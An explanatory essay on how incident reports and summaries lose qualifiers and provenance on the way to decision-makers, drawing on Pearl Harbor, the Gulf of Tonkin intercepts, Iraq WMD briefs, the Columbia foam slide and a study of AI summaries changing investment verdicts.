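# How incident summaries mislead the people who decide on them

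## How an incident report reaches a decision-maker

An organization's leaders have seldom seen the attack, accident or computer fault they must make a decision about. The report reaches them through a chain of people and, increasingly, computer programs, each of which rewrites it, usually making it shorter. A minister or chief executive therefore decides from a summary, often a summary of other summaries, with no time to compare it with what the first witness reported. Intelligence officers, psychologists, organization theorists and computer scientists have studied what goes wrong in this process.

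In an invented case, a guard at a border post hears two loud bangs at 2:10 a.m. from the direction of a fuel depot three kilometers away and sees a glow. The guard radios this in, adding that the cause is unclear, that a tanker was unloading at the depot earlier in the night, and that nobody there is answering the phone. The duty officer, with six other messages waiting, logs "two explosions at fuel depot, possible attack" and sends that to regional headquarters. An analyst there knows that hostile drones have been crossing the border all week and forwards "suspected drone attack on fuel depot". The minister's adviser reads this at 3:00 a.m., wakes the minister and says that the enemy hit a fuel depot overnight. Nobody in the chain has lied, but the minister must now decide whether to hit back.

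A real report passed along a similar chain on the morning of December 7, 1941, after the destroyer USS Ward and a patrol plane sank a small submarine shortly before the Japanese air attack on Pearl Harbor, the American naval base in Hawaii. According to Time's *How Pearl Harbor Happened*, the sinking took place between 6:33 and 6:45, and the ship's report reached the naval base watch officer at 7:12, who notified his chief of staff. The air attack began at 7:55, so more than a third of the warning time had passed before the report reached its first recipient.

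*Inside The White House Situation Room* (Donley, O'Leary and Montgomery) describes how the top of such a chain worked in the 1980s and 1990s. Duty officers went through hundreds of incoming cables while following newswires and television. When news of an event broke, they consulted other operations centers and phoned the key officials. The National Security Adviser, the President's senior aide on foreign and defense matters, was responsible for telling the President. The duty officers then wrote a "Sit Room Note", an account of the event with the latest reports from other centers and perhaps a map, which might go straight to the Oval Office. The duty officers were fairly junior, and a watch team might have no specialist on the region in crisis.

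The most obvious reason for passing reports through a chain of people is volume. Donley and his co-authors point out that there is always more intelligence than senior people have time to read, so somebody has to summarize it. The Situation Room routed nearly 1,000 messages to National Security Council staff in its day-to-day work. Leaders also need sleep, so somebody has to decide when to wake them. If a foreign head of state died in the night and no American was in danger, a call at 5 a.m. might be soon enough. Some raw intelligence also means little to a layman. Before Pearl Harbor, a radio unit in Hawaii tracked Japanese warships by their call signs and the direction of their signals, and the fleet's commander relied on daily summaries written by the unit's specialists.

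Secrecy can also keep information from the people who need it. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, under the code name Magic, and Japan would have changed its codes if it had found out. The Central Intelligence Group, the CIA's forerunner, reviewed the findings of Congress's Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack (1946) in *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946). According to that review, the War Department sent no Magic to its commander in Hawaii because it did not trust the Army's own codes to carry it. The Navy sent the Pacific Fleet estimates or paraphrases from time to time, and the head of Army intelligence thought the Navy would pass such material to the Army in Hawaii. Two admirals in Washington thought the fleet's commander was receiving Magic, and neither checked in more than six months.

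The *raw report* is the first record of an event, such as the guard's radio call, an intercepted message or a sensor log. A *relay* is any person or system that receives a report and passes on its own version, such as the duty officer, the analyst, the adviser or a program that writes summaries. *Compression* means shortening a report to fit a limit on length or reading time. A *qualifier* is a caveat, comparison, condition or expression of doubt that a reader needs in order to interpret a claim. "The cause is unclear" is a qualifier and so, less obviously, is the mention of the tanker. *Provenance* is the record of where a claim came from and which relays passed it on. *Summary distortion* is a difference between a summary and its source large enough to support a different decision, whether or not any sentence is false.

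### What can change on the way up

A relay can change a report in four ways: it can leave something out, make a claim sound more or less certain than it was, drop the source, or add something the raw report never contained. The report that reached the minister in the invented case had all four changes.

Every summary leaves something out, and the harm depends on what is omitted. Between December 3 and 6, 1941, Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, received four reports that Japanese diplomats were destroying their codes and confidential papers. Nearly all the Army and Navy experts who later testified took that to mean war. Kimmel did not tell General Walter Short, the Army's commander in Hawaii, and explained afterwards that he had not thought it vital. Short testified that nothing else would have influenced him so strongly, and that with this news he would have ordered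 a more serious alert. He was defending his record, so he had good reason to say this. The Central Intelligence Group also reports evidence that Short's staff had heard of the code burning by another route, and Congress's committee doubted that anyone could know what either man would have done with fuller information. Still, Kimmel's decision not to pass on the reports he received kept Short from judging their importance for himself.

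Certainty can shift through small changes in wording. In the invented chain, the cause of the bangs goes from "unclear" to "possible attack" to "suspected attack" to a plain statement that the enemy hit the depot, and no single step looks outrageous. Kimmel's picture of the Japanese carriers changed in a similar way. A Navy intelligence summary dated December 1 recorded the belief that most of them were in home waters. The next day, his own intelligence officer stressed that there was no reliable information on two carrier divisions, four ships in all. Kimmel still accepted that they were probably at home, taking mild reassurance from a gap in the evidence, but six carriers went on to launch the attack.

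The minister also does not know that the whole story comes from one guard, who was three kilometers away at night. Secrecy routinely causes this kind of loss, because a paraphrase protects a codebreaking source by hiding what the source was. The committee thought that Washington could have circulated more of the Magic material in paraphrase. Provenance includes who handled a message as well as where it came from. In 1941 nobody initialed the Magic messages on reading them, so the committee could not establish for certain who had seen which.

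Added content is the hardest of these to condemn outright. The analyst's knowledge about drones was accurate and might have been useful. Supplying context is also part of a relay's job. Situation Room staff drew on reports from several centers, and according to Donley and colleagues, they sometimes had to tell their principals that the press had the story wrong. But an addition can mislead when the reader cannot tell it from the original report, and by three in the morning "drone" looked like something the guard had seen.

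All of this can happen without deceit. Someone relaying a report may leave out the tanker because it seemed trivial, or write "suspected" because that is the customary word on the form. Dishonest officials can use the same methods, and omission suits them well because it leaves no false sentence to find. But it is usually much harder to establish why someone changed the text than what changed. An inquiry that looks only for liars will clear a chain of honest people without preventing them from making the same mistake again.

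### Judging a summary by the decision it supports

Suppose the adviser had been more careful and had told the minister only that there were two loud bangs and a fire near the fuel depot at 2:10, that nobody at the depot was answering, and that hostile drones had been active along the border all week. Someone checking this summary against the guard's message and the drone reports would find every statement true. The minister would still think of an attack, but would probably wait for daylight if also told about the tanker. Checking each statement separately cannot catch this problem, because the fault is in which facts the adviser chose to include. The better test is to ask which decision the summary supports, and whether the full source supports the same one.

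Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, built an experiment on this idea, using company filings and transcripts of calls in which executives discuss their results. AI models judged from the full document whether the outlook for investors was bad, neutral or good, and judged again from a summary. A change in verdict is called a *decision flip*. A summary could change the verdict while remaining factually correct, by keeping the headline results but dropping the caveats and comparisons around them. Because the readers were AI models and not investors, the experiment is better evidence about what summaries lose than about how people react to the loss.

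The experiment also measures how often verdicts change with no summary involved, as any such test must. When the models that Lee and colleagues used read the same full filings again, they reached a different verdict on 7.0% of them. Only changes beyond that rate count against the summary. All four one-pass summarizing methods compared at this stage changed verdicts at more than twice that rate.

The test compares a summary with its source, not with what actually happened. If the guard mistook thunder for explosions, a faithful summary will still mislead the minister. If drones did hit the depot, the adviser's version was correct, but it still distorted its source. The result also depends on the decision being made. A summary that omits the tanker is good enough for someone deciding whether to send fire engines.

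The test also doesn't cover a reader who receives a good report and misjudges it. On the evening of December 6, 1941, an intelligence officer brought General Short the record of an odd telephone call between Honolulu and Japan that included questions about aircraft, searchlights and the ships in harbor. The officer told him that an FBI agent was alarmed by the call. The warning reached Short intact, but he and his intelligence chief suggested that the officer was perhaps "too intelligence conscious".

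### Where the study of the problem began

Much of the early thinking came from official post-mortems. The U.S. Senate (1942) printed the first Pearl Harbor inquiry's report within eight weeks of the attack, and six more inquiries followed before Congress held its own. The principles that the Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack drew from the disaster included a warning that there is "great danger in careless paraphrase of information received" and a requirement that a paraphrase keep the true meaning of the original. The committee also wanted field commanders to get important intelligence together with headquarters' estimate of its significance. Later cases came from the Cold War. President Kennedy set up the Situation Room after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, and reviewers later re-examined the reports of an attack on American ships in the Gulf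 of Tonkin in August 1964.

In 1958 the psychologist Donald Campbell used information theory, the mathematics of signals and noise, to catalogue the typical errors people make as links in a communication system. The encyclopedia entry *Campbell, Donald Thomas* credits information theory with inspiring the work, which had partial support from the Office of Naval Research. Campbell observed that random noise in a message looks like noise, so the next person can see that something is wrong. A person passing on a message, however, fills in the gaps, so the result looks sensible and fit to act on. This plausibility "can accompany a total loss of the input message", as quoted in the essay *Humans, Bias, and Communication Phenomena*. In the same year, James March and Herbert Simon's book *Organizations* gave the name *uncertainty absorption* to the habit of passing on the conclusion drawn from evidence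 without the evidence and its doubts.

### Language models as relays

Many of the newest relays are language models, computer programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers start with a mathematical function that has a vast number of adjustable values, often billions, and tune those values on an enormous body of writing until the program is good at guessing the next word or piece of a word. Further training makes it follow instructions. When asked for ten key points from a forty-page file, it writes them piece by piece, with each piece depending on the file and on what it has written so far. It can reword everything, and nothing in this basic procedure compares the finished summary with the source. A model can therefore make the same four changes as a tired duty officer, and like Campbell's human link, it makes them in fluent prose.

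Organizations turn to these programs because there is too much to read, which is also why the Situation Room needed duty officers. The programs are also very cheap. When Lee and colleagues had a model condense management's commentary in 300 quarterly filings to about 4% of its original length, the computing cost $6.69. Models increasingly shorten long documents before a person or another model acts on them, and when one summary is based on another, the losses of information can build up.

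The chain can also start with a language model. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, running programs and sending messages. When something goes wrong, the raw report is the agent's *transcript*, the stored record of its messages, reasoning and actions. A transcript can be far too long for the engineer in charge to read, so a second model may read it first and pass on a few lines.

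## The Gulf of Tonkin reports of 4 August 1964

On the night of August 4, 1964, the destroyers USS Maddox and USS Turner Joy, in the Gulf of Tonkin off North Vietnam, fired hundreds of shells at torpedo boats that were almost certainly not there. By the next afternoon, carrier aircraft had bombed North Vietnam's naval bases and an oil depot. On August 7, Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which gave President Lyndon Johnson a legal justification for the war that followed.

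A real attack on August 2 had shaped everyone's expectations. Three North Vietnamese torpedo boats had attacked the Maddox, which was carrying a van of eavesdropping equipment along a coast that South Vietnamese commandos had been raiding with American backing. American listening stations gave good warning. On August 4, both the warning and the most persuasive evidence of an attack again came from *signals intelligence*, meaning intelligence drawn from intercepted communications or electronic emissions.

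Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, reconstructed the night from those intercepts in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* (2001), written for the agency's classified journal. He concluded that no attack took place and that North Vietnam's navy had spent the night salvaging two boats damaged on August 2. During the real attack on August 2, the listening posts had picked up orders, tracking reports and talk between boats. On August 4 they picked up none of these. On August 6 they intercepted a North Vietnamese recap of recent combat, which covered the fighting of August 2 and August 5 but mentioned none between those dates.

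The order of events matters, but the recorded times are confusing. Military messages used Greenwich time, marked Z, which was four hours ahead of Washington daylight time. Hanyok labels his Washington times as standard time, though some are evidently daylight times. The table therefore takes its Washington times from Lawrence Levinson's *Chronology of Events* (1964), a Pentagon timeline finished the same month.

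| Washington | Greenwich | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7:15 a.m. | 1115Z | Marines at Phu Bai warn of a possible operation against the destroyers |
| 9:52 a.m. | 1352Z | The destroyers report continuous torpedo attack |
| 10:40 a.m. | 1440Z | Phu Bai reports that the torpedo boat named in its warning needs a tow |
| 1:04–2:50 p.m. | 1704–1850Z | Johnson agrees over lunch to a retaliatory strike |
| 1:27 p.m. | 1727Z | The patrol's commander sends his doubts |
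| 2:38 p.m. | 1838Z | Analysts at San Miguel release a harmless reading of the first intercept |
| 3:33 p.m. | 1933Z | NSA issues a translation that seems to confirm the attack |
| 4:47 p.m. | 2047Z | The Defense Secretary and the Joint Chiefs begin reviewing the evidence |
| 6:15–6:38 p.m. | 2215–2238Z | Johnson formally approves the strike |
| 10:43 p.m. | 0243Z | The first strike aircraft take off |

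### A guess sent as a plan

The warning began when Marines at Phu Bai, a listening station in South Vietnam, intercepted the opening of an order for three North Vietnamese boats to prepare for "military operations" that night. They never got the rest of the message, and the part they had didn't name a target. The Vietnamese phrase translated as "military operations", *hanh quan*, can also mean a long march or movement, which for a boat would be a voyage.

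The Marines added the target themselves. They sent a Critic, a critical message that takes priority over ordinary traffic, warning of possible naval operations "planned against the Desoto patrol" (Desoto was the code name for the destroyers' mission). In a follow-up 25 minutes later, they wrote of "imminent plans" for action, "possibly" against the patrol. Captain John Herrick, who commanded the patrol from the Maddox, then told Pacific headquarters that he had information indicating an imminent attack by torpedo boats. The intercept had mentioned only one torpedo boat, which needed fuel before it could sail.

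The alert did not tell readers that the Marines had inferred the target, and this omission was more serious than the later loss of the word "possibly". Without that qualifier, Herrick took the alert for an intercepted North Vietnamese plan, and his crews expected torpedoes. Sonar operators reported more than twenty, but nearly all were the sound of their own ships turning hard at speed. Pilots overhead could see the destroyers' wakes but no boats.

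While the guns were still firing, analysts at Phu Bai corrected the Critic. They reported that a tug was taking two damaged torpedo boats home and that one of them, the only torpedo boat named in the Critic, would apparently not take part in any military operations. This left very little basis for the Critic's warning. In Hanyok's view, NSA should have cautioned everyone who had received the Critic, but it did not.

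NSA issued a situation report at 9:30 that evening, about an hour before the strike aircraft took off. Near the end, its analysts conceded that "subsequent messages", which they did not identify, suggested that none of the named boats had been involved. This should have cancelled the warning, but the analysts instead proposed that the attackers had come from another base, Quang Khe. Hanyok calculated that boats from there would have needed to average nearly seventy miles an hour, about 58 percent above their top speed, and the only boats known to be stationed there carried no torpedoes.

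### The harmless reading traveled slowly

Navy analysts at San Miguel, in the Philippines, had intercepted the same order and read it as an instruction to refuel. They titled their report "Replenishment of DRV Naval Vessel" (DRV is North Vietnam). A message's *precedence* sets how soon it is sent and read, and they sent this one at Priority, two levels below a Critic and one above Routine. The report went out seven hours and 23 minutes after Phu Bai's alert. By then the destroyers had stopped shooting, and the President was finishing the lunch at which he agreed to retaliate.

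San Miguel's analysts made no mistake in rating their message Priority, because a boat taking on fuel is not urgent news. But analysts set a message's precedence by what they think it means, so when two stations disagree about one intercept, the more alarming interpretation will normally arrive first, and people will have acted on it before they see the other. The ordinary rules gave San Miguel's analysts no reason to mark a refueling urgent, and they could have done so only if they had known that their report contradicted a Critic.

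At 1:27 p.m. Washington time, Herrick sent a message at Flash precedence, a very high priority, saying that many of the reported contacts and torpedoes appeared doubtful. He blamed freak weather and overeager sonarmen, noted that the Maddox had made no visual sightings, and suggested a complete evaluation before any further action. The message took between an hour and a half and two hours to reach the Pentagon's command center. A high precedence speeds up a message only when most other messages have a lower one, and Admiral Ulysses Sharp, the commander in the Pacific, explained that "our Flash messages have choked up the circuit." He said he had told everybody to stop using Flash.

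Sharp telephoned the gist to the Pentagon at 1:59, which limited the damage from the delay. Nine minutes later he called again with the latest on sunken boats, and said he had no doubt that a torpedo attack had occurred, though many of the individual torpedo reports might be wrong. *Chronology of Events* contains no record of anyone passing Herrick's doubts to those at the White House lunch before it ended.

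It would also be a distortion to say that Herrick, who was at the scene, reported no attack. A little over an hour after his first message, he sent another saying he was certain that the original ambush was genuine and citing witnesses who had seen cockpit lights close to the Maddox. He added that he could not even estimate how many boats there had been. The U.S. Naval Institute printed both messages in a 2008 article. An honest summary of his position that afternoon would have had to include both.

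### Two messages become one

The translation NSA issued at 1933Z settled the matter for many officials. It looked like a North Vietnamese account of the battle. The writer claimed to have shot down two planes and added, "We sacrificed two ships and all the rest are okay". He thought the enemy ship might also have been damaged.

Hanyok traced this text to two intercepts from San Miguel. In the first, the North Vietnamese reported shooting *at* two aircraft, damaging at least one, and losing two *comrades*. He thinks this referred to August 2 because it matches that day's claims and casualties. In the second, an observer reported seeing enemy aircraft fall into the sea. The observer was probably on the coast or in a boat near it, watching American flares and star shells come down. San Miguel's analysts had issued the two intercepts separately, but NSA's analysts combined them and so misdated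 losses from the August 2 battle to August 4.

His evidence that the two intercepts were joined is strong. The second had its own North Vietnamese message number, which it would not have had if it were the end of the first. How "comrades" became "ships" is harder to explain. The Vietnamese words, *dong chi* and *tau*, have nothing in common, and the original Vietnamese text is missing from NSA's archive, so nobody can check what the translators read.

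An apparent time-zone error weakens another of Hanyok's arguments. He says that the first message was ready for transmission at 1542Z, barely an hour after the destroyers opened fire at 1440Z, and that this was too soon for a report on a battle still going on. But the ships were already reporting a torpedo attack at 1352Z. The destroyers kept Saigon time, an hour ahead of the time Hanyok uses for the Gulf, and he seems to have confused the two. If so, the message was ready about two hours after the first shots, when the shooting was nearly over. The case for two separate messages still holds, but the timing alone does not rule out a report on that night's events.

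A small watch team at NSA, probably fewer than ten people, was handling all this on shifts of twelve to sixteen hours, and some of its linguists were only a year or two out of language school. One linguist later recalled that they were unsure whether the message concerned that night's events. They released it because the time of the intercept fell within the time of the supposed battle. Hanyok calls the decision an analytic "coin toss", but the translation gave readers no indication of the analysts' doubt. This was what March and Simon call uncertainty absorption, except that here nobody had written the conclusion down. The analysts gave a plausible text to people who were desperate for news of a battle, and those readers drew the conclusion themselves.

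### What NSA's summaries left out

NSA then wrote a series of summaries, and in October a longer chronology, all supporting the claim that the attack had happened. Hanyok counts fifteen published intelligence reports behind this official version. He found 122 relevant reports, along with watch-center notes, interviews and message traffic, and calculates that the summaries and the October chronology omitted nearly 90 percent of the available signals intelligence.

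Hanyok identified 59 reports bearing on the events of August 4. The chronology used six of them, described in its introduction as "representative samples". Most summaries omit most of their source material, so the proportion alone proves little, but these six were the only reports that could be taken to show aggressive intent. The compiler omitted the other 53, which included the reports on the salvage work, the instructions to North Vietnamese boats to keep away from the Americans, and the signs that North Vietnam had lost track of the destroyers.

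Some of the evidence kept in the summaries had also lost its context. In the first summary, NSA's analysts wrote that two presumably North Vietnamese aircraft had apparently shadowed the destroyers on August 3, and quoted a merchant ship's message about "two bombers". In San Miguel's original, the merchant ship reported that two single-propeller planes had come to look at it, about sixty miles from the patrol. They were probably American planes from the carrier Ticonderoga.

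A later summary contained the sentence "Khoai had met the enemy". Researchers searched for the original for years before Hanyok found it in an order to a patrol boat, intercepted after the shooting had stopped. The torpedo boat T-333 was to mobilize when the patrol boat met the enemy. The summary presented this instruction about a possible future clash as a report of a past one. NSA had not invented either intercept, but the summaries omitted the source references required for that kind of report, so readers could not look up the original and see the difference.

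On August 6 a representative of the Defense Intelligence Agency told NSA that Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, found the third summary insufficient for his purposes. NSA's analysts had claimed in that summary to show "irrefutably" that the North Vietnamese had fought a planned battle. NSA went back through its material, found a gap in the hours before the supposed attack, and asked the eavesdropping team on the Maddox for proof. The team replied within five hours that it had none. The October chronology did not mention the gap, and NSA later used that chronology to answer congressional inquiries in 1968 and 1975.

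Hanyok believes that people at NSA deliberately skewed the summaries to support the claim that an attack had happened, which they thought was true. He found no memo ordering this and no conspiracy, and the staff he cites firmly denied bending to pressure from the administration. He infers intent because every omission and alteration supported that claim. This pattern is decent evidence of slanted selection but weaker evidence that the slant was deliberate, because people who are sure an attack happened will also tend to set aside whatever doesn't fit.

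The U.S. Naval Institute article misreports Hanyok's own study as concluding that some of the intercepts "were falsified". He had written that the material was not manufactured, and that the analysts had taken fragments of real intercepts out of context.

### The rebuttal and the reply

NSA declassified the study late in 2005, after the researcher Matthew Aid requested it and, according to History News Network, senior officials tried to block its release. Louis Giles, NSA's director of policy and records, responded almost at once in NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005). He accepted that the attack probably never happened and found Hanyok convincing on the two joined messages, though he thought the intercepts alone could not prove the point either way. But he objected to the charge that NSA had kept the full picture from the administration.

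Giles's main argument was that NSA had distributed all of its intercepts to the CIA, the Joint Chiefs, the DIA and other customers. One NSA manager at the time recalled that officials downtown wanted the material to do their own analysis and weren't much interested in what NSA thought. Giles also argued that NSA had passed on its doubts, even about a single word. Johnson wrote in his memoirs that experts had told him "two comrades" might mean two boats or two men. Finally, Giles argued that the intercepts had not determined the decision, because McNamara told the Senate in 1968 that they were "not the deciding factor".

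Giles also answered the smaller points. He thought that the Marines' assumption about the target was prudent after August 2, and that most commanders would prefer a false warning to none. He argued that NSA was in no position to contradict eyewitnesses aboard the destroyers, and that the October chronology was for internal historical use and went to very few people. He said the Vietnamese text could be missing because NSA routinely destroyed raw intercepts after issuing a final report, or that NSA might have given this one to the DIA.

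Hanyok replied to Giles's article in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006). He found from the Senate transcript that the famous phrase came from Senator Stuart Symington, not McNamara. Symington had offered it in what Hanyok considers a friendly attempt to help a witness out of trouble, and McNamara had agreed. Hanyok is right about the words, but Giles is still partly right about the substance. Just before that exchange, Symington had asked whether McNamara would have reached the same conclusions without the intercepts, and McNamara, who had just called them "one of the major factors", answered "Yes". McNamara was testifying four years after the event and defending his own decision, so neither statement should carry much weight.

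Hanyok has the better case on the disputed word. Two offices had issued contradictory translations, and the way to settle which was right was to check the Vietnamese text. Instead, the President heard that one word had two meanings, which it doesn't. Giles had also pointed to Defense Department chronologies from late August that recorded the uncertainty. Hanyok could find only Levinson's, which mentions only boats, though he acknowledges in a note that an earlier chronology has "possibly two boats" beside "two comrades". So the doubt did reach the President, but in a form that made it look like a minor question of translation.

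Hanyok also cited a memo of August 31, 1964 that proposed the chronology as a joint postmortem by NSA and the DIA, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it was an internal history. He pointed out that the missing documents were finished reports and their attachments, which NSA did not routinely destroy.

The argument about distribution is harder to settle, partly because the two men are talking about different things. Giles may well be right that every intercept went out to somebody. But NSA also summarized the intercepts, and readers who trusted those summaries had no obvious reason to search dozens of separate reports for the one about a tugboat. Sending out the raw reports does not excuse a misleading summary of them. NSA says on the *Gulf of Tonkin* page, where it released the documents, that it does not intend to prove or disprove any one set of conclusions.

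### Whether the reports caused the strike

When McNamara and the Joint Chiefs sat down at 4:47 p.m., their purpose, in Levinson's words, was to "marshal the evidence to overcome lack of a clear and convincing showing". They settled on five items:

- The Turner Joy had come under automatic fire while a searchlight lit it up.
- One of the destroyers had seen cockpit lights.
- A North Vietnamese boat had shot at two American aircraft.
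- North Vietnam had announced the "sacrifice" of two boats.
- Admiral Sharp had determined that there was an attack.

The third and fourth items on the list both came from the 1933Z translation, and Sharp was relying on it too, so the list contained fewer independent facts than it appeared to.

The timing suggests that a bad translation did not start the bombing. At 9:55 that morning, with the first reports of the fight still coming in, McNamara was on the telephone to Secretary of State Dean Rusk about retaliation. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Telephone Conversation* (1964) records that McNamara was inclined to go beyond the boats and "pick out a target of our own". Johnson agreed to a strike at lunch, or at about 1400 EST by Hanyok's account, and in either case before the translation existed. Johnson also had political reasons to strike. He was running for election against Barry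 Goldwater, a noted hawk, and his officials had drafted a resolution on Southeast Asia in June and shelved it until a better moment.

The strike was still in doubt at 4:08, when McNamara asked Sharp whether there might have been no attack. Sharp allowed a "slight possibility" and recommended holding the order until they had something definite. At 5:23 Sharp, now satisfied, called back and told the Pentagon that the intercept about the sacrificed ships "pins it down better than anything so far". The translation most likely removed the last obstacle to a strike Johnson had already chosen. The timing complicates this account, since *Chronology of Events* records a first teletype of the strike order at 4:49, two minutes into the meeting that was supposed to weigh the evidence.

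Johnson would have learned from a faithful summary that the warning was an inference, that the torpedo boat mentioned in it was under tow, and that the message about losses might well concern August 2. That summary would have supported waiting until morning, but nobody can say whether he would have waited. Ray Cline, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, later recalled that he and his colleagues had instructions to give only the facts, "with no elaboration on the nature of the evidence", because Johnson disliked uncertainty. Cline was speaking with hindsight, and many officials claimed afterwards that they had been skeptical all along. If he was right, though, it would have been hard to get a better summary to the President.

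Six weeks later, on September 18, two more destroyers on the same kind of patrol fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts and claimed to have sunk as many as five boats. The Joint Chiefs prepared another strike but also ordered a search of the area for the next morning, as Herrick had suggested in August. The searchers found no debris or oil slick, and Johnson did not retaliate.

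## What is lost when a report is shortened

NSA's compiler may have had a motive for leaving out 53 of the 59 reports on August 4, but an honest writer with no such motive can also mislead the reader when shortening a long report. Most of the report has to be left out, and some kinds of information are much more likely to be cut than others.

A writer who shortens a report by ranking each fact separately will keep the striking facts and lose the ones readers need to interpret them. Suppose a duty officer has to reduce 400 facts to 20 lines. "Two explosions at the fuel depot" ranks high by itself. "A tanker was unloading there earlier" looks trivial by itself, because it matters only for how it changes what the explosions probably mean. The officer will therefore rank it too low, and including it would also take a line that could have gone to another headline.

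A summary can change a reader's judgment by leaving out only a few details. In one case from Lee and colleagues' experiment on investment verdicts, AI models summarized an earnings call by the arms maker Lockheed Martin. Its managers said Golden Dome, a planned American missile shield, was an opportunity still too fluid to quantify. They also warned that, although they had taken charges on some older programs, they couldn't guarantee that no more problems would follow. One model wrote that "Munitions and Golden Dome are the main new upside" and left out the warning. A second model kept both qualifications. The AI model playing the investor was neutral after reading the full transcript or the second summary, but optimistic after reading the first.

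### The President's daily briefs on Iraq

In October 2002, five months before the United States invaded Iraq, American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal statement of their joint view, on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. They judged that Iraq had biological weapons, probably had chemical ones, and was rebuilding its nuclear program. All three judgments were wrong. President George W. Bush appointed the WMD Commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, to find out why. Its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) compares the estimate with the President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles the President receives each morning.

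The commissioners thought the daily briefs were even more misleading than the estimate. They called the briefs "more alarmist and less nuanced", although the intelligence behind them was not markedly different. They partly blamed the format, writing in *Case Study*, the report's chapter on Iraq, that the articles' brevity "leaves little room for doubts or nuance" and that the headlines leave none. For example, the estimate's nuclear judgment was the view of "most agencies", held with "moderate confidence", and neither phrase would fit in a headline. They also found headlines more alarming than the text beneath them, and suggested replacing them with bare labels such as "North Korea-Nuclear".

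Analysts wrote the briefs separately from the estimate, often from the latest incoming reports and over a long period, so this is not a clean test of what shortening does. The commissioners saw only a limited cross-section of the briefs. They also found other faults, such as repeating one source's claims until they seemed to come from several sources, and not passing on later doubts. The best evidence that shortness itself mattered comes from a senior intelligence officer, who told the commission that policymakers were sometimes surprised when longer reports gave a different view from the one they had taken from the brief.

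A longer document did not solve the problem either. The estimate ran to 90 pages, almost twice the usual length, and the commissioners thought this encouraged people to rely on its summary, the Key Judgments, which had fewer caveats than the full text. They also thought the length gave the impression that there was plenty of evidence, when there was very little.

### The slide on Columbia's foam strike

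In January 2003, 81.7 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam broke away from its fuel tank and hit the left wing. While Columbia was in orbit, a team of engineers estimated the damage and briefed others at NASA with slides from Boeing, a shuttle contractor. Columbia broke up on its way home on February 1, killing all seven crew members. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reproduces one of the slides, with a critique by Edward Tufte of Yale University, an expert in presenting information.

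The slide's title was "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". A busy manager would probably think this meant the damage estimate erred on the safe side. According to Tufte, "conservatism" referred to the choice of test models, not the predicted damage. On the last line, the engineers gave the foam's volume as 1,920 cubic inches, against 3 cubic inches in the tests. The foam was therefore 640 times larger than anything in the data they had used to calibrate their model (later analysis put the figure at 400), so they had very little basis for predicting the damage. Tufte suggested "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" as a better title.

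The engineers included this fact, but at the bottom of a slide that arranged eleven short sentences on six levels, under a title that suggested the opposite. Their wording also made it harder to see what mattered, because they used "significant" or "significantly" five times with meanings that, in Tufte's reading, ranged from barely detectable to enough damage to kill everyone aboard.

NASA staff had already trimmed the briefing to fit the schedule, but it still took 40 minutes. They then cut it to a three-minute item for the Mission Management Team, the managers in charge of the flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board saw this as a general pattern, in which information gets "rolled-up" and simplified as it rises through a hierarchy. Anyone cutting 40 minutes to three will tend to keep the titles and drop the last lines, which here would have removed the reason to doubt the reassuring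 titles.

Whether a better slide would have saved the crew is less clear. Tapes of the meetings show the team's leader rushing toward a conclusion she had already reached, that the strike was no threat to the flight. Managers had also refused the engineers' request for pictures of Columbia in orbit. The fatal hole was in a carbon panel on the front edge of the wing, while this slide dealt with the protective tiles. Still, managers who understood that the test data were nearly useless would have had a strong reason to order the pictures.

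### How often a summary changes the decision

Both inquiries worked backwards from a disaster, so neither could establish how often ordinary shortening changes a decision. Lee and colleagues measured this using 300 quarterly filings and 297 earnings calls from companies in the S&P 100, an index of large American firms, covering the first three quarters of fiscal 2025. They had GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, reduce each document to 20 bullet points.

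Two other small models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, played the investor. From the text alone, each gave probabilities for three outcomes over the next quarter: "bear" (the shares lose more than 5%), "bull" (they gain more than 5%) and "neutral" (anything between). Each model read every text three times. The researchers averaged the probabilities and treated the likeliest outcome as its verdict. They then calculated how often the verdict changed:

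Flip rate = (1/N) × Σ 1[top(Qᵢ) ≠ top(Pᵢ)]

Here N is the number of documents, Pᵢ is the set of averaged probabilities after reading document i in full, and Qᵢ is the corresponding set after reading its summary. "Top" gives the most likely outcome, which is the verdict. The bracketed term is 1 if the two verdicts differ and 0 if they match, so the flip rate is the share of documents whose summary changed the verdict.

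A flip rate treats a narrow change of mind like a complete one and ignores any shift that leaves the verdict standing. The researchers therefore also used *total variation distance* (TVD), which measures how far the probabilities moved:

TVD = ½ × ( |Q(bear) − P(bear)| + |Q(neutral) − P(neutral)| + |Q(bull) − P(bull)| )

The total variation distance (TVD) runs from 0, when the two sets of probabilities are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap at all. Suppose a model gives 5% bear, 90% neutral and 5% bull after reading a full filing, and 5%, 55% and 40% after reading its summary. The TVD is 0.35, a large shift, but the verdict is still neutral. If the model instead goes from 48% neutral and 47% bull to 47% neutral and 48% bull, the TVD is only 0.01, but the verdict changes to bull.

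| What the model read | Verdicts changed, filings | Verdicts changed, earnings calls | Cost of summarizing the filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full document again | 7.0% | 5.7% | – |
| Plain summary | 31.5% | 24.9% | $6.69 |
| Summary told to keep context | 21.2% | 22.1% | $8.06 |
| Best of two, checked against the source | 19.5% | 19.9% | $9.07 |

Replacing the full filing with a plain summary changed the verdict on nearly a third of the filings, more than four times the rate for rereading the full filing. The average total variation distance (TVD) tripled, from 0.050 to 0.153.

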